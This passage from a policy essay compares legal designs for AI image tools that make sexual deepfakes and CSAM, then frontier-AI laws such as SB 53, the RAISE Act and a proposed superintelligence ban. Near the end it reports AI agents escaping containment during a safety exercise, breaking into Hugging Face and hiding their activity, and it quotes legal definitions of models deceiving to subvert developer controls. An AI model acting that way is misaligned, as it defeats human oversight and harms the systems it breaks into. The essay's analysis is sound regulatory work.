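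Incident logs record what happened when real users tried to produce prohibited images. One confirmed incident proves that the system could produce such an image, without requiring a tester to break the law. Logs can also establish a minimum rate: if a company confirms 50 prohibited images from a million attempts, r was at least one in 20,000. However, the company has to recognize both the attempts and the successes, and a company that looks harder will find more, so a court should not treat a short log as evidence of a safe product. Logs are no use before release, and nobody keeps them for an open-weight model on a home computer.

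How useful these substitutes are in court depends on what the law requires someone to prove. A regulator that has to show only that CSAM is a foreseeable outcome could rely on component tests and a failed proxy test. A prosecutor who had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model can produce CSAM would probably want an actual image, either from a real incident or from a tester legally allowed to make one.

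## Five cases under every design

An investigator can test some image models in a browser, while others are files on thousands of private computers. How people distribute a tool also affects whom a law can reach and how much it burdens those who use the tool lawfully. The table applies the five designs to these cases:

- a hosted, general-purpose chatbot like Grok that edits photographs and has weak filters;
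- a website, run from abroad, for undressing people in photographs;
- an open-weight image model that its developer released without any sexual purpose;
- an adapter that someone trained on ordinary photographs of one woman and put online;
- a model whose training set contained CSAM, although nobody has shown that it can produce any.

In the first four cases, the training pictures were lawful, and someone has used the tool to make and publish a realistic fake nude of a real woman without her consent. "Covered" means that the wording of a law of that design applies to the person named in the cell.

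| Case | Output law | Training-data law | Purpose test | Capability test | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Covered: user | Not covered | Not covered | Covered: company | Covered: company |
| Undressing website | Covered: user | Not covered | Covered: operator | Covered: operator | Covered: operator |
| Open-weight model | Covered: user | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |
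| Adapter of one woman | Covered: user | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Model trained on CSAM | Not covered | Covered: whoever knowingly keeps the pictures | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |

### The general chatbot

British and European regulators first responded to Grok with laws written for social networks. On January 12, 2026, Ofcom began investigating whether X had done enough to keep illegal images from spreading. Three weeks later, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Online Safety Act mostly covers what users share with each other or find through a search. When a chatbot makes a picture for one user without searching the web, the act generally applies only if the picture is pornographic, and then it requires only age checks.

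A man who used the Grok app in March 2026 to make a fake nude of a colleague, and did not share it, could therefore be guilty of the new creation offense. Ofcom, however, had no power to act against the company whose servers made the picture. Ministers can now extend the act to more chatbots, but they must first make regulations.

Ofcom tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, setting aside the questions about protecting children from pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, lists no findings after nine months. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its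 worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from X, or internet providers to block it.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, can examine more of the process. Its investigation, which began on February 3, covers xAI as well as X. The regulator is looking at whether the companies used personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, and whether they had safeguards against harmful edits of people's pictures. A single data protection case can thus cover both training and safeguards, even if every training picture was innocent.

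The EU also started with the spread of images. On January 26 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three published annual risk reports. In one report, X classified the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item."

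Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. The slow pace of the Grok case supports that objection. But the Digital Services Act requires only very large platforms and search engines to assess such risks, so the Commission may first have to establish that each version of Grok is part of X or closely connected to it. Vergnolle argues that it is. The new ban in the AI Act avoids the dispute because it applies to an AI system wherever the provider offers it.

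A safeguard test would also change which evidence matters. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, a year in which the service reached an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Those numbers are weak evidence of what Grok was for, but a regulator could use them to argue that xAI's precautions were inadequate.

In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on January 14 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Private plaintiffs have sued in federal courts in California. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that one class action had grown to five plaintiffs by July. One of them, a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of her at age 11, and that he chose Grok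 because it was less restrictive than other tools.

Two families in Arkansas and a British member of Parliament have also sued, according to a court brief by the Minnesota Attorney General. The Attorney General also says that SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in these and other cases. That is far more than any regulator has yet made the company pay over Grok's images, but it is an accounting estimate that also covers other kinds of claims.

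The two state attorneys general who sued in November allege that xAI built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). This allegation could change the "not covered" result under the purpose test, because a company that builds and advertises a sexual feature has given prosecutors evidence of its purpose. xAI could answer that the mode was for pictures of invented adults, which England's section 99 does not cover. The case would then depend on whether the feature accepted photographs of real people and what the company did about it.

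xAI blames the users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making CSAM with Grok, its first such case, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. A court doesn't have to choose between him and the company, since he could be responsible for the request and xAI for supplying a tool that carried it out.

The general chatbot is the clearest case for combining an output law with a safeguard test. If a country has only the output law, courts can convict one user while the chatbot keeps serving others. If it has only a safeguard test like the EU's, a user who gets past good filters breaks no rule if the image is for personal use, which the EU's ban excludes. With both, the user is liable for the image and the company is liable for its filters.

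Lawful users lose fairly little, because a hosted service can refuse to undress people and still remove strangers from holiday pictures. Its filter will also block some consenting adults and satirists. A capability test like Minnesota's would restrict lawful users more, since a company that could be liable for any nude image has little reason to let anyone make one.

### The undressing website

All three tests for tools cover the operator of an undressing website, so the choice among them matters less than whether anyone can find the operator. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024, mainly under California's existing unfair competition law. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000. The city achieved these results without a new AI statute, but many of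 the other operators were abroad or hard to identify.

In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for not having proper age checks on its nudification site, and £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information. Itai Tech could have met the age-check duty by making sure its customers were adults, and still made fake nude images of women for them. Section 99 has since made supplying the tool an offense in England, but police can enforce it only if they can reach the supplier.

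The traffic figures do not suggest that enforcement has shrunk the business. Sixteen nudification sites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month, according to material from the anti-sexual violence organization RAINN in the Minnesota brief. In October 2026, the ten most popular sites alone had more than 38 million. The comparison is rough because the lists of sites differ and the visits may have been counted differently.

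Closing a site also leaves traces that lead people to other sites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, including 46 women. For 26 members, the search engine still listed pages on domains that no longer existed, some of which the authorities had seized. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's findings on deepfake forums are consistent with this.

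Only eight of the 50 members appeared in fake sexual images that were still online, but Shultz and colleagues found 22 on "gateway" pages, which put a link to an undressing tool beside a politician's name, biography or portrait. A gateway page neither contains nor makes a fake nude, so an output law doesn't cover it, and the person who runs it may not count as a supplier of the tool. Minnesota's ban on advertising nudification services would fit much better. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's ban to cover gateway sites, and they want search engines to drop every result from a seized domain.

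*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that on December 2, most of the leading nudifier sites appeared to rely on customers ticking a box to confirm that they had consent. Reporters at Indicator, which investigates digital deception, uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected the picture for its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six returned a nude image for free.

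The test picture showed no real person, so those six results do not in themselves break the EU's ban, which protects identifiable people. They are still good evidence about the sites' safeguards, because a site that checked whether the person pictured had consented would have had to reject the picture. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process pictures or legal protection for tests using photographs donated by real people.

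Enforcement is easier against the companies that the sites depend on. Indicator found that the sites used services from Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta was running advertisements for the platform behind one of them. In June 2025 Meta had sued the Hong Kong company behind another group of undressing apps because the company kept advertising after Meta removed its ads. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps that could digitally undress people on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. Google and Apple then removed some of them.

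Shultz and colleagues would require app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. Each country's authorities would have to enforce this duty, but Austria had not named an authority to enforce the existing ban when it took effect, according to a press release from its Green party (Grüne, 2026).

No combination of the five designs brings a foreign operator to court. A purpose test together with duties for intermediaries could still work, since the test would identify the illegal sites and the duties would apply to companies within reach of police and regulators. The purpose test alone burdens lawful users little, but the duties could burden them more, because a payment company that fears liability may drop lawful adult sites rather than examine each one.

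### The open-weight model

Two of the sites that Indicator tested sent customers' photographs to a model they labeled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The label could be wrong, and the operators may have modified the model. The arrangement still shows how a purpose test can work when the underlying model is neutral. The operator has made a tool for undressing people in photographs, so the law can hold the operator liable without deciding anything about Qwen.

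The gap lies between the developer and the finished website. Many people try open-weight models through pages that others set up on sharing sites such as Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that AI Forensics tested nine of the top image tools there, and seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation.

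A tool that works from a plain prompt takes no special skill to use, so Minnesota's exemption for tools that require skill would probably not protect the person who offers it. The EU's test could also cover that person, at least if the activity is commercial, because the material is a predictable result and there are no filters. If the tool runs on the host's computers, the host may share responsibility. The host is better placed than the original developer to add a filter because it can change the page immediately.

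The plaintiffs in the California class action have added the model's developer, Stability AI, as a defendant. They allege that the company released Stable Diffusion 1.0 without adequate safeguards. According to SC Media, they say that other developers could bypass its classifiers and that Stability later weakened stronger protections after users complained. If the plaintiffs can prove that Stability weakened its protections, that would be powerful evidence under a safeguard test, because the company would have had a better measure and given it up. Under a purpose test, it would show at most that Stability cared more about its users' complaints than about the risk.

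Capability tests restrict legitimate uses more in this case than in the others. Almost any good open-weight image model can depict naked adults or learn to, so a strict ban would cover models that artists, researchers and small companies use for other things. It would also come too late for the copies they already have. An output law and a safeguard test together cover the person who makes a fake nude and the business that turns the weights into a product, while leaving the model available. They do not help a woman whose neighbor makes a fake nude of her at home and never shows it to anyone, because nobody is likely to find out, even though in England he may have committed an offense.

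Shultz and colleagues also want the EU's rules to cover "the misuse of open-weight models." Lawmakers would have to decide who such a rule applies to. A rule for people who build undressing services would add little to the present ban, while one that made developers responsible for misuse by any of their users would be close to Minnesota's rule.

### The adapter of one woman

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable files for making deepfakes of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the files depicted women. Some depicted celebrities, and others depicted people with small Instagram followings. Making a file took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

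These numbers measure the supply of files and the interest in them, not how often people used them for abuse. One user may download a file and never open it, while another makes a thousand nudes with it. Some of the files also had lawful uses. For example, a model of an actor's face can be used to make a parody film poster. But many had labels that pointed to sexual use, which is the sort of evidence a prosecutor would need under section 99.

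Most of these files were on Civitai, a site where hobbyists share models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all content that depicts real people. Some users uploaded their copies elsewhere, and two months later 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of the files. The ban probably still made them harder to find for people who did not know where to look, but nobody has measured how many people stopped making them.

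Civitai's rule is much easier to apply than a purpose test, because a moderator only has to decide whether the file reproduces a real person, not why someone made it. The rule is also too broad, because it removes the parody poster and an adapter that a human model trained on her own face.

A legislature could write a narrower training-data law that prohibits training an adapter to reproduce an identifiable person without her consent. No law in the table does this for adults, and Texas's training offense protects only children. A training-data law suits an adapter better than a general model, which can produce the same result by combining other pictures. An adapter for a private individual needs her pictures, and its maker usually keeps them in one folder, where police could find them.

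Such a law would still cover a shrinking part of the problem, since an image editor like Grok needs only one photograph and no adapter. Unless the law made an exception for politicians, it would also restrict satire of them, because they rarely consent to being satirized.

Without that law, a purpose test and an output law together cover most of the conduct. The purpose test can apply to a man who offers the adapter on a forum for fake nudes, even before anyone has used it. The output law can apply to a stranger who downloads the same file from a general art site and uses it to make a nude. A man who posts the adapter on the art site with an innocent description may escape both. Only the host is then in a position to act, and it may not know who the woman is or whether she agreed.

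### The model trained on CSAM

Possession law covers anyone who knowingly keeps the pictures, but it does not clearly cover a model trained on them. It is also hard to prove that the developers of early models knew the pictures were in their training data. Stability released Stable Diffusion 1.0 more than a year before the Stanford audit found links to CSAM in LAION-5B. The plaintiffs suing Stability allege that the training data contained explicit material, a broader category than illegal material.

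The survivor who sued xAI over its training data in August also alleges that Grok produced new images of her, so her case differs from the one in the table. But she is seeking to represent other survivors in California's federal courts, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Many of them may be unable to identify any output that depicts them, so their claims would depend entirely on xAI's training records.

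The absence of any known output is weak evidence that the model is safe, because American testers risk prosecution if they look for one. Under the EU's rule, a regulator could start from the training data but would still need evidence of what the system as a whole can reliably produce.

Cleaning the dataset matters to the survivors in the pictures, but a model that is equally capable afterwards is just as dangerous to future victims. A duty to check and clean the data would help the survivors, and a safeguard test would apply to whatever the model can still do. Together, the two rules would cover a developer who deletes the pictures but leaves the model's ability intact, and one who has good filters but keeps copying the pictures.

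Checking a dataset against lists of known abuse images barely affects lawful users. An order to destroy the model would harm them much more, since every customer would lose it over pictures that may have contributed little to its capabilities. Such an order is easier to justify if the developer knew about the pictures before training or if the model reproduces a particular victim's likeness.

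## The same choice in laws on the most capable models

Some AI laws aim to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Their drafters, like those of image laws, have used training inputs, capabilities and outcomes as triggers. But the training input is usually the amount of computing power rather than the content of the data.

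| Law or bill | Training computation | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption | "High-impact capabilities"; serious incidents |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations | Developer's revenue; critical safety incidents |
| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 10^26 operations | Developer's revenue; safety incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | 10^25 operations or more, for a temporary pause | Superintelligence; any of six "precursor" traits |

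### Why legislatures count computing power

Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (additions and multiplications). Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish basic information about each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

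A developer can estimate the number of training operations in two ways. For a typical language model, it is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The developer can also multiply the number of chips by their actual speed and the training time. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each running at 40% of a capacity of 10^15 operations a second, performs 2 × 10^19 operations a second and passes 10^26 in about 58 days. The developer has to book the chips in advance, so it knows roughly which side of the threshold it will be on before training starts. It can't know the model's capabilities that early, and even later its assessment depends on how testers elicit them.

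Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for this trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds* because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, outsiders can check how much was used, and the expense keeps academics and small companies below the threshold. They recommend the threshold only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. Regulators would then need other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what precautions a developer should take.

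Under a compute threshold, a developer's duties don't depend on what the model learned, so a developer that removes every document about dangerous viruses has the same duties as one that keeps them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI partly avoided this. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and SB 53 has no lower threshold for biological models.

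Compute thresholds would be nearly useless against sexual deepfakes. An early version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours on A100 chips to train, according to its developers. Even if the chips ran at top speed throughout, that is about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, one-sixtieth of the EU's threshold. Hobbyists can make adapters for such models on home computers in minutes.

### How a fixed number goes out of date

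Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between computation and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast for a fixed threshold to work. Small new models kept outperforming much larger old ones. She preferred thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10^26 threshold, in September 2024 for a similar reason, saying that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but much lighter duties.

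Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 about 27 months later. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. V3 rivaled leading American models of the time on many tests, with about a third of the computation that triggers the EU's presumption.

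Distillation weakens the threshold further, because training a model to imitate a stronger one can take little computation. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but that may be a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the stronger model. To address this gap, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost more than $5 million.

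A model can also perform better if it does more computation while answering. Since late 2024, developers have offered "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before replying, and a company can run many copies at once. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argued that this shift undermines rules based on training computation. A model that is harmless when a student runs it for a minute may be dangerous when a company runs a thousand copies for a week.

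For these reasons, a fixed threshold misses some models it should cover. As investment rises, it also covers more models than it should. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A threshold that instead covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year.

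Regulators can correct some of these errors. The Commission may change the EU's threshold, designate a model that falls below it, or accept a provider's argument that a model above it poses no systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes much stricter, worldwide limits on training, but concedes that new development methods could make even these less effective.

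### Bans on capabilities that may already exist

The EU's number stands in for a capability test. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models." This definition changes as models improve, so it doesn't go out of date as a fixed number does. But a model that could help a novice make a virus may no longer meet the definition after a competitor releases a more capable model, even though the first model is no safer than before.

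The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, instead uses absolute capabilities to define the systems it would ban. It would cover any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

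The bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic," one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six listed traits. One trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including a system's capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

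Reason objects that the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' existing models. It cites a press release in which the sponsors say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another trait the bill lists. The first claim has independent support. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026, AI was completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A defendant could argue that automating a quarter of the work is not automating "the process," but would risk up to 20 years in prison if the court disagreed. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

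The sponsors answer that existing systems are the reason for the bill. When racing toward a cliff, "you hit the brakes," Sanders said in a statement quoted by Stan. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of his hopes for medical breakthroughs. His assurance fits the temporary pause better than the list of traits, because the pause exempts systems trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. The two sides therefore largely agree about which models the bill covers, but disagree about whether society should stop using them.

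The wording still matters to people outside the leading laboratories. Many ordinary chatbots can write a convincing lie, so a court would have to decide how much ability to "deceive humans" counts. The ban on possession could also apply to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model with a listed trait. Like Minnesota's nudification act, the list defines systems by what they can do. A safeguard test would allow a company to have a system with a dangerous ability if it keeps that ability under control.

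*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill has also divided people who favor regulation. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but opposed a permanent ban by one country when the sponsors announced the plan. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, which would drop most of the listed traits but keep the one that is hardest to define.

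### Reports after something goes wrong

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also use outcomes, mainly to make developers report them. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell California's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
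- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last can apply before anyone is hurt, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. It is narrow enough that it might not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). No death or injury was reported, so whether California could demand a report would probably depend on what the exercise was designed to elicit and how much the episode revealed about future risk.

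New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to SB 53, and its duties begin on January 1, 2027. The legislature's version also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass harm, but the amendments removed that rule. The law now mostly requires developers to disclose plans and report failures. California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for a company large enough to have the full set of duties. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more.

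### What carries over from image laws

Prosecutors can wait until someone makes an illegal image because the victim, the courts and the law will still exist afterwards. The punishment comes too late for that victim, but it may deter the next offender. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a rule against human extinction has to operate before the harm, and so objects to proposals that define the forbidden AI as whatever could lead to extinction. It recommends strict liability for clearly defined precursors, as in nuclear treaties. Sanders and Casar's bill also targets precursors, but its phrase "could lead to" does not define them clearly.

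Incident reports are still useful if they cover near misses. An attack that injures nobody can reveal a weakness that would matter in a more capable model, and other developers can check their own systems for it. To get these reports, a legislature should define incidents broadly and keep the penalty for reporting low, whereas a law that punishes outcomes needs a narrow definition.

Laws on the most capable models face almost the same problem of proof. Testers can't ask a model to guide a novice through making a real pathogen, just as they can't ask an image generator for CSAM, so in both cases they have to rely on harmless substitutes. But the standard for an adequate safeguard is very different. One failure in a million attempts would be an excellent record for a filter against fake nudes, but not for one against help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

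Legislators also learn less from experience. Researchers counted millions of Grok's images and could see what changed after each new restriction. Nobody can measure in the same way whether a threshold of 10^26 prevents catastrophes, because years may pass without one whether or not the rule is good.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that a company should come under the rules because of its size as an AI developer, measured for example by its annual spending on AI research and development. The rules would then apply to how it runs its business, including its security and how it uses models internally before releasing them. A company could not avoid the rules by training a model with slightly less computation or by shifting computation to run time, because its spending would still bring it under them.

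SB 53 already does some of this through its revenue test, although revenue is a poor measure of research. A company that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing would have only the lighter duties, however capable its model. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 seems to use a similar combination, since it defines both "frontier model" and "large frontier developer," according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

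This approach works only while the danger comes from a few large companies. It would miss a small firm that distills a powerful model, and anyone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight one. It would already fail for sexual deepfakes, because many undressing websites are small businesses and a single hobbyist can train an adapter. If dangerous abilities keep getting cheaper to build, a law on catastrophic risk that starts with the largest companies will eventually need a second trigger to cover everyone else.
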